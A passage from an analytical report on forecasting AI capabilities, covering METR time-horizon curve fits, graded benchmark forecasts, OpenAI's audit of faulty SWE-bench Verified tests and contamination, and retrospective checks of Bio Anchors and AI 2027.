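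Tasks of similar length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

The author tried four curves for ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. For each curve, the author estimated the probability it would give each result if that result were left out of the fit, then added up the logarithms of those probabilities. The totals differed by at most about 6 points, and all four curves had a Brier score of 0.067. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 results, a 6-point gap would be equivalent to giving each actual outcome a probability of 60.4% instead of 60%.

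Read directly as Bayesian log odds, 6 points would favour one curve by about 400 to 1. But the totals are estimates with standard errors of their own, and the author treats the four curves as tied. They gave these dates for a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
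| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line implied a doubling time of 4.3 months. The author also tried a curve with a singularity, but the data barely changed the singularity date assumed at the start. The intervals are too narrow, as the author says, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. Each interval also depends on its curve being the right one, so none of them covers the disagreement between the rows.

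In a follow-up, Korenblit allowed for errors in the human times and added a curve made of two joined lines. This curve bent in early 2024 and received 64% of the stacking weight, and the straight line received the rest. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win".

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The same post claims that METR's 80% horizons are too long by about a factor of ten. The argument depends on whether an 80% success rate means 80% on a task of average difficulty for its length or 80% on a random task of that length.

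Suppose the odds of success on an average one-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose also that half of one-hour tasks are easier, with odds 16 times higher, and half are harder, with odds 16 times lower. The success rates are then 98% and 20%, which average 59%. Easier tasks can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while harder ones can lower it by up to 80. At a 50% success rate the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same horizon.

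For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on random tasks. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. The random-task estimate is more relevant to the official, because an attack may not be of average difficulty.

However, METR's researchers disputed that METR measures average tasks. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of all difficulties, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. The post's author accepted that the original description was wrong but did not agree that METR was measuring random tasks. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar model using the random-task definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, not a tenth of them. He suspected that the post's analysis treated errors in experts' time estimates as real differences in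 difficulty. The factor of ten is therefore doubtful, although the distinction behind it is sound.

Changing the definition delays both forecasts by less than two years. With the straight line, the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves from February 2029 to October 2030. With the quadratic, it moves from February 2028 to January 2029.

### Why equal scores can give different dates

The post's scores were close partly because its test hardly depended on the growth curve. If the analyst leaves out one of GPT-5's results, they can still estimate its ability from the others, whichever curve connects it to the models before and after. Epoch AI's test was harder because it withheld all later models, but six months is a short time for two smooth curves to diverge.

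An example with real estimates shows how slowly this can happen. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 60 minutes in its January 2026 table, and it later put Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. The models came out in February 2025 and February 2026. With $h$ in minutes and $t$ in years since the first release, both of these curves pass through the two estimates:

$$\log_2(h/60)=3.78\,t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2(h/60)=8.27\,(1-e^{-0.6t}).$$

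The first is a straight line on a log scale and doubles every 3.2 months, faster than in the Bayesian reanalysis. The second slows down and levels off at a little under two months of work.

| | Straight line | Slowing curve | METR's January estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 195 minutes | 232 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 425 minutes | 476 minutes | 320 minutes |
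| Horizon reaches 16 hours | March 2026 | April 2026 | |
| Horizon reaches one month (167 working hours) | February 2027 | November 2028 | |

The straight line is a little too low for GPT-5, and the slowing curve is too high by about the same amount. Both are too high for Opus 4.5. The curves never differ by more than 20% in the year between the two releases, while the upper end of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end. Yet the curves reach a one-month horizon 21 months apart.

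More data from the same task suite wouldn't have helped much in choosing between the curves. METR says its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and the curves reach that level within about three weeks of each other. They don't differ by a factor of two until October 2026, when they are at about 74 and 36 hours.

### A singularity caused by a fitting error

In 2025, soon after METR published its estimate for GPT-5, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that METR's data fitted a hyperbola much better than an exponential. The formula was

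$$H=\frac{C}{(t_S-t)^q},$$

where $H$ is the horizon and $t_S$ is the date when it becomes infinite. That date was November 2025 with $q=1$, May 2026 with $q=2$ and November 2026 with $q=3$.

The post's author had published the code, and a reader found the mistake in it. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both curves by their squared errors on the horizons. Those errors depend almost entirely on the longest horizons, and fitting to logarithms gives those no extra weight, so the exponential was at a disadvantage.

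When the reader fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential's total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with $q=2$. A longer reply gave the hyperbola's error as 0.209, but the exponential still fit better. The hyperbola did even worse when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The original author confirmed the mistake and corrected the post.

The reply didn't present this as proof that growth would stay exponential. It also included two other fitted curves. One had an accelerating growth rate and looked almost identical to the exponential, but predicted much faster growth. The other was S-shaped and predicted much slower growth. It had a lower error than the exponential but more parameters.

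The same mismatch appeared in an argument for a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. On this curve, growth was fastest in June 2025, so the slowdown had already begun. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge et al. fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Ge et al. acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, and that they had scored the curves on the same data used to fit them.

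A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the point of fastest growth. The longest time horizons METR measured were about one hour in February 2025 and 2.3 hours that August, so a sigmoid that passes near these values and grows fastest in June would level off below five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the first model released after the analysis departed from the predicted plateau.

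Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a system's basic ability and one for reasoning. The product can look exponential for years if one technology takes off just as another levels off, but only while new breakthroughs keep arriving. Their curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, so no backtest ending before then could have distinguished the two.

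As a rule of thumb, Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't know what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted $T$ years has an $x/(T+x)$ chance of ending within the next $x$ years. Forecasters still have to decide when the current AI trend began, because counting from 2019 gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years, while counting from the 2024 bend gives about 50%.

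### What later data show

The hyperbola with a singularity has done worst. METR was still estimating horizons of 11 to 12 hours after the singularity dates for $q=1$ and $q=2$ had passed. The date for $q=3$ fell in the week before METR's update of 20 November 2026, which, according to Newsroom America, found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That finding also counts against an early plateau, at least on tasks that a computer can score.

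Later ECI data fit a straight line well for reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A line fitted to the reasoning models that set ECI records up to March 2026 predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5 in June. They scored 161.7 and 162.5, so the line was one to two months behind, and both predictions fall within Epoch AI's 90% intervals. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results arrive, so this isn't quite a real forecast. The test also covers only three months, and a quadratic with slight curvature would probably have passed it too.

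METR's estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that allowed for uncertain human task times, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports the estimated slope if the trend is a straight line, but doesn't show that a straight line is the right shape. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

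The best evidence for a further acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. After 11 weeks there, METR reported in November 2026 that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Epoch AI's table omits them.

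Part of it may also be Anthropic catching up. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best model was about three points behind the leader in November 2025, but by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. A company that starts behind the frontier and catches up to it improves faster than the frontier does.

METR's explanation for the acceleration matters more for the choice of curve than the 1.9 does. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If better models speed up the work of making the next ones, growth should keep accelerating. That would give the official a reason to prefer a quadratic or power law, which no backtest has done. But METR called the 80% very uncertain and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Before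 publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outside analysts can't check the explanation.

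## Six methods tested on one leaderboard and used on other benchmarks

The growth curves in the previous section track broad measures of capability, but the official may need a narrower forecast, such as the score that AI systems will reach on a test of hacking skill by a given month. Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn (2025) used past data to compare six ways of making such forecasts, then used the one they picked to forecast scores on three benchmarks that were not part of the comparison. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, hosts a summary. The forecasts were for January 2026, so anyone can now check them.

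### Six routes to a benchmark score

Each method starts from one of two inputs, which are a model's release date and the computing power that went into its pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text). The researchers measured computing power as the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations. Two of the methods go directly from the input $x$ to a benchmark score $s$ between 0 and 1, using a sigmoid. In its simplest form this is

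$$s=\sigma(ax+b),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The other four go through an intermediate measure of general ability, $z$. A straight line predicts $z$ from the input, and a sigmoid then predicts the score from $z$:

$$z=cx+d,\qquad s=\sigma(gz+h).$$

One of the intermediate measures is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' responses and choose the one they prefer. The ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ are meant to predict those choices, so that model A wins with probability

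$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead in rating should win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%. Unlike a benchmark score, the rating has no maximum, so it makes sense to extrapolate it linearly.

The other intermediate measure is the first principal component of benchmark scores. This is the weighted sum of a model's scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this single number captures most of the variation in scores. *Observational Scaling Laws*, an earlier study, found that it explained around 80% of the variance.

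Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives $s=\sigma(gcx+gd+h)$, which is also a sigmoid in $x$, so the longer routes can't produce any curve that the direct ones can't. The routes differ in the data used to fit their coefficients. To fit the line from release date to Elo, the analyst can use every leading model with a rating, including models that nobody has run on the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues saw this as a partial remedy for the small number of leading models.

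### The backtest

The researchers took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking based on six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. They used expanding-window cross-validation with three splits and counted errors only for frontier models, the best at any given time, because they wanted to forecast those models.

| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through the principal component |
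|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

An error of 0.1 corresponds to ten percentage points on a benchmark. The most accurate method used release date to predict the principal component, then used that to predict the benchmark score. Adding Elo as an intermediate step cut the error by 24% when the forecast started from release date, but raised it by 66% when the forecast started from compute. Adding an intermediate measure therefore doesn't always make a forecast more accurate.

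The principal component did better than Elo from both starting points. This is not very surprising, because the principal component summarises benchmark scores, while Elo reflects which chat answers people prefer. A model can win votes with a clearer or friendlier answer without getting better at mathematics.

The best two methods differ by only 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues warn that there are few frontier models, almost by definition, so their forecasts should carry large uncertainty. With three splits, one unusual model could plausibly have reversed the order of the top two. The 0.197 for compute through Elo is far enough from the other results to be a better reason for dropping a method.

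### Two steps away from the tested result

For their forecasts, the researchers used the second-best method, release date through Elo, because release dates and Elo ratings are often public even for models whose developers disclose little else. Calculating the principal component would have required scores for every model on the same benchmarks with comparable prompts. The researchers called their chosen method "competitive" and did not claim that it was the best.

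Using the runner-up cost little if the backtest is a fair guide. The other change was much larger, because none of the three benchmarks they forecast resembled the ones they had tested on:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.
- Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.
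- RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as fine-tuning a small language model. A score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start, and 1 matches human experts.

These are agent benchmarks, in which a language model works on each task over many steps, inside software called a scaffold that lets it run commands and shows it the results. Question-answering benchmarks have nothing comparable, so a backtest on one can't show how much the scaffold matters.

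The chosen method used the same kind of line from release date to Elo as in the backtest, but the researchers had to fit new sigmoids from Elo to the agent benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, they fitted the sigmoid to 17 models. The backtest error of 0.095 doesn't measure how accurate these new sigmoids would be.

Separate forecasts covered low and high elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation forecasts assumed a simple scaffold and no extra computing power while the model worked on the task. The high-elicitation forecasts were based on the best publicly reported scores. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation results, so it got only a low-elicitation forecast.

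### Grading the forecasts

Epoch AI collected most of the outcomes to grade a different set of forecasts, from a survey run by the AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores at the end of 2025 and the survey's median forecasts.

| | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
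| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a slightly higher score, a record 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, which would reduce the error to 5 points. Both errors are smaller than the typical error in the backtest.

The low forecast did far worse. Its conditions most closely match SWE-bench's "Bash Only" setting, where every model gets the same small program, which lets it type commands and read the output, and no other tools. Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that Claude Opus 4.5 came top in this setting with 76.8%. That model was already available in January, so the forecast of 54% was about 23 points too low. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's models in the comparison, scored 70%.

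The comparison is imperfect because the 76.8% comes from a run with a high reasoning setting, while the low forecast assumed no extra computing power during the task. Part of the miss therefore comes from a change in how people run models, but an official would have wanted the forecast to anticipate that change.

The best score on Cybench had reached 82% by the end of 2025, 16 points above the high forecast. The researchers expected 66% in January 2026 and 90% that December. A sigmoid through those two points reaches 82% in about July, so systems got there roughly half a year early. The official cares most about this benchmark, and the forecast underestimated progress on it, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

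The RE-Bench forecast is harder to grade because the score of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks, and the forecast of 0.73 assumed little elicitation. Still, the best score at the end of 2024 was about 0.6, so the actual gain was roughly four times the forecast gain. The researchers had expected a score of 1 in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome fell inside that interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans nearly eight years.

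All three headline forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, though on SWE-bench Verified the margin depends heavily on the starting score. The best result was 55% before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and 71.7% afterwards. Measured by absolute error, the high forecast has a skill of 0.76 with 55% as the starting score and 0.34 with 71.7%. The skill is 0.66 for the high forecast on Cybench and about 0.25 for RE-Bench.

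The survey is a tougher baseline. Its median forecast was within a point of the model's on SWE-bench Verified and four points lower on Cybench, so both missed in the same directions by similar amounts. The survey median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench, where respondents were asked for the best score, which allowed for more elicitation. Overall, the statistical method, which had a published backtest, did no better on these three benchmarks than the median guess of survey volunteers.

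### The scaffold mattered more than the method

In the backtest, the average errors of the best and worst methods differed by 11.5 percentage points, and those of the best two by 1.3. The low and high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified came from the same method and differed by 33 points. Gaps in average error and gaps between forecasts are not quite comparable, since two methods can miss by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the difference in scale is large. On Cybench the two forecasts differed by only 11 points, which the researchers attributed to the limited effort to optimise scaffolds for it.

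Published results for a single model show how much the set-up can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch AI's scaffold, according to the post *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is a Very Good Model*. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports 77.2%, using a scaffold with only two tools, for running commands and editing files. The same model also holds the record of 82%. These scores span 17 points, but the model's release date and Elo rating would be the same for all three.

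"Simple scaffold" is therefore too vague a description for grading a forecast. The 54% forecast missed by 11 points if graded on Epoch AI's figure for Sonnet 4.5, and by 23 points if graded on Anthropic's. Test setups also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, after which models' scores rose significantly.

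The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds also shrank. The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points in January 2026, but the results with simple scaffolds were only about 4 or 5 points below the best results. Developers had probably trained newer models to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do. A sigmoid fitted to older models in a simple scaffold would not capture this change, because it treats the relation between Elo and agent performance as fixed.

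By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the same small agent program that the "Bash Only" setting uses. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that simple scaffolds would reach 90% in January 2028, at least 16 months after they actually did.

### An outcome in doubt

All this grading treats the scores as accurate. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

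They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

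The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were ones that o3 had struggled with. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The high forecast of 87% was above that, and the actual score of 80.9% was just below it.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem, to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or specific details of the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning used knowledge of the project's release notes to supply a parameter that the description didn't ask for.

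Bad tests lower the score by failing correct work, while memorised answers raise it without the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Dropping the 82 faulty problems leaves 418. On those, the system's official score of 80.9% would rise to about 97% if it had solved none of the faulty problems, or about 89% if it had solved 31 of them. The forecast of 87% is too high compared with the official score but too low compared with either of these. Correcting for memorised answers among the sound problems would lower the figure again by an unknown amount.

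The benchmark's error rate may be lower than 16.4%. Epoch AI has estimated it at 5 to 10%, although all the models it had tested by the end of 2025 had together solved only 87% of the problems, which suggested that the highest achievable score might be lower than that estimate implies. Opus 5 later scored 97%. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers faulted. The score alone doesn't show whether many of those problems were solvable after all or newer models have learned what the faulty tests require.

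The forecasts can still be graded against the official scores as predictions of a published number, but an official who wants to know how well AI systems write software has much less evidence. OpenAI recommends switching to SWE-bench Pro, which CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes as a harder set of 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Switching requires fitting a new sigmoid to little historical data, so the forecasting record on the old benchmark is only indirect evidence for forecasts on the new one.

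### Did the backtest justify the choice?

The backtest gave a fair reason to use Elo as an intermediate step when forecasting from release date, and a good reason not to when forecasting from compute. It couldn't justify confidence in the agent forecasts, because it never tested the sigmoid that converts Elo to an agent's score. A small test that withheld the newest of the 17 models and predicted their scores from the rest would have been noisier, but it would have measured error on the agent scores being forecast.

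In all the large misses, the forecast was too low, and the misses may well share a cause that Pimpale and colleagues identified before the results came in. They had fitted almost all their forecasts to models that improved mainly through larger pre-training runs, but developers were starting to spend more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before answering. The researchers warned that even their high forecasts could therefore be too conservative, and some of the team thought they were. If this shift explains the misses on Cybench, RE-Bench and the simple scaffold, they are closer to one failure than to three separate ones.

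Another of the six methods might not have done better. The method that uses the principal component would also have relied on the older models. Starting from compute might have been worse, because the researchers counted only pre-training compute, which leaves out the compute use that was growing. Choosing among methods by their past errors can't remove an error they all share.

The stated intervals did not cover it either. To get a range of dates for each threshold, the researchers refitted their model to 10,000 random resamples of the data. This shows how much a date depends on which models were in the sample, but every resample comes from the same period of AI development. The official would have been right to take the warning about reasoning models seriously and move the Cybench dates earlier. A shift of about half a year would have been right for the 82% threshold, though the backtest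 contained no information about how far to move the dates.

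## Bio Anchors and AI 2027 checked against events

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores about a year ahead, so anyone could soon grade their forecasts. Nobody can yet grade forecasts of when AI will transform the economy, but some of them come from models with many parts, which analysts can check as data arrive. Two well-known examples are Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Many people now think Bio Anchors was too slow, while the AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario as too fast.

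### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took a weighted average of several biological comparisons, or anchors. The most intuitive ones start from how much computation a human brain does and ask what it would take to train a neural network that does as much.
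2. Project how much computing power a developer will be able to afford each year, given falling prices and growing budgets.
3. Allow for algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less computing power.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The steps are uncertain, so the result is a range of dates. *Biological Anchors*, an early summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives probabilities of 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

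If growth rates stay constant, the wait in years is

$$T=\frac{\log_{10}(R/C)}{\log_{10}(g\,a)},$$

where $R$ is the computing power required with today's algorithms and $C$ is what the largest training run uses today. Each year, affordable computing power grows by a factor of $g$ and algorithms become more efficient by a factor of $a$.

In 2020 the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs $10^{35}$ (a number picked for illustration) and affordable computing power grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, the wait is $12/\log_{10}(4.68)$, or about 18 years. If they become three times as efficient each year, it is less than 12. Making the requirement a thousand times larger adds only three years at the faster rate and four and a half at the slower one. An error in a growth rate can therefore matter more than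 an enormous error in the anchors. (Real dates would be later than in this example, because no company can multiply its spending forever.)

### The parameter that was most wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that most of the premises held. AI improved mainly because developers used more computing power, and better algorithms acted roughly like a multiplier on it. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were also close, even though both changed fast. But the retrospective judges the headline date, in the 2050s, to be about twenty years too late.

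That judgement compares one set of forecasts with another. The retrospective puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and in 2022 Cotra had already moved her own date to 2040. But transformative AI had not arrived by the time of the retrospective. Bio Anchors gave a 10% probability to arrival before 2031, so even an arrival in 2030 would not contradict it. The evidence against its parameters is stronger, because analysts have since measured some of them.

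John Crox published one of these measurements in 2025, in a report card on a later version of the model. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that real computing power had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had become 3.0 times as efficient each year, so "effective compute", the product of the two, had grown 10.7-fold a year (the factors are rounded). Cotra had left out the increasing length of training runs, which contributed to the growth in real computing power. But the largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year.

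| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to halve the computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 68% | 16 months |
| Cotra's forecast for transformative AI | 30% | 32 months |
| Epoch AI's later data | 200% | 8 months |

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading image-recognition models until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and found that matching it took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She thought the paper's rate was probably too fast, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody had built.

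Later research found the opposite. According to the retrospective, measured progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve, and the difference can be tenfold. Hernandez and Brown's validation target, matching AlexNet, had become an easy task, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier even if they measured it accurately.

On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error, and the gap between AlexNet and the frontier accounts for the rest. She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", so an analyst deciding in 2020 which part of the model to check first could have started with algorithmic progress.

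### Repairing the model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model that added a feedback loop. As AI systems take over more research tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster, which produces better AI systems. According to the retrospective, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson had kept a low estimate of algorithmic progress, so the revision did not correct the worst parameter.

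With its original settings, the interactive version of Davidson's model reaches full automation of the economy in about 2040. Correcting its growth rates for computing power and algorithms to match Epoch AI's moves that date to late 2034. If the user also assumes that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, the estimated requirement for full automation falls from $10^{36}$ to about $2\times10^{32}$ operations, and the date moves to between 2028 and 2030. The first change is based on measured growth, but the second depends on a guess about how much research AI could do in 2024 and on a curve that converts that guess into a requirement for full automation.

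Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in 2021. He argued that nobody understood how transformative AI would work, so averaging guesses about its requirements could not produce a good estimate. One anchor counts all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, and over 90% of that comes from nematode worms. Defenders answer that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the dates. But that doesn't fully answer the objection, because if one anchor is irrelevant, the others may be badly chosen too.

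*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions the Bio Anchors report does not make about how developers will build transformative AI and how closely overall forecasts should follow the compute estimates. This is a fair defence of the model as one input among several, but a weaker defence of the 2052 date, which many readers took as the report's answer.

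Even Bio Anchors' premise about computing power is uncertain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that no leading company had completed a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though they are very unsure because companies disclose so little. If they are right, AI kept improving through 2025 without the growth in the largest training runs that Bio Anchors relies on.

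Repairing Bio Anchors seems better than discarding it. Rejecting the model for its late date would also discard its fairly accurate forecasts of spending and prices, and analysts can measure and replace the faulty input. However, nobody can check the required amount of computing power until the event happens. The official could use a corrected growth rate from the model with some confidence, but should treat the date as one possibility within a wide range.

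### The pace-of-progress multiplier

AI 2027 describes a detailed scenario in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) during 2027. The scenario includes many numbers for 2025 and 2026, such as benchmark scores, revenues and computing power. To grade it, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier, which is 1 if events keep to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 if they move half as fast.

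A simple way to calculate the multiplier is to divide the time a change takes in the scenario by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the multiplier is about 0.33.

Other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario has the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The multiplier for METR's 80% time horizon is 1.04 when measured against a central run of the timelines model behind the scenario, but 0.66 against the curve that the AI Futures Project originally published, which contained an error.

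In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined these results into a headline figure of about 65%, based on aggregates that ranged from 58% to 66%. They calculated these aggregates after grouping the predictions into categories. Without this grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but they consider these worse indicators.

An invented example shows how the same predictions can produce such different figures. If four predictions about computing power each have a multiplier of 1.0 and one about research speed has 0.3, the mean of the five is 0.86 and the median is 1.0, but the mean of the two category averages is 0.65. Averaging by category stops four closely related predictions from counting as four separate successes, much as climate scientists give less weight to models that are near-copies of others. But the result then depends on how the grader defines the categories, and a category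 with one doubtful estimate can count as much as one with several good ones.

The choice of aggregate affects the dates. If the scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full coding automation 21 months later and superintelligence after 33, the official can divide both intervals by the multiplier:

| Grade | Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario as written | 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
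| February, headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| February, mean of predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| February, median of predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| August, low end | 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| August, high end | 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The 65% row matches the dates that Lifland and Kokotajlo published, late 2027 to mid-2029. They don't expect the pace to stay constant, though, so they allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff and moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

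In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the aggregation method. But they had removed older predictions from the list, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. Removing expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means that not all of the rise since February can be counted as faster progress. To separate the two effects, a grader would need to score the same list on both dates.

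### Self-grading and the meaning of a scenario

People have an interest in grading their own forecasts kindly. Lifland and Kokotajlo have partly addressed this concern by publishing a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and how they resolved it. They also used the less flattering figure as their headline. Outside evidence is consistent with their grading on one measure, since respondents to the AI Digest's survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

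The spreadsheet is less useful when the outcome is itself an estimate. One prediction, about how much AI speeds up software research at the leading companies, scored badly, largely because Lifland and Kokotajlo later lowered their estimate of the speed-up for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was only about as high as their original estimate for the start of the year. The same people supplied the forecast, the starting point and the outcome, so an outsider can check the arithmetic but not the result.

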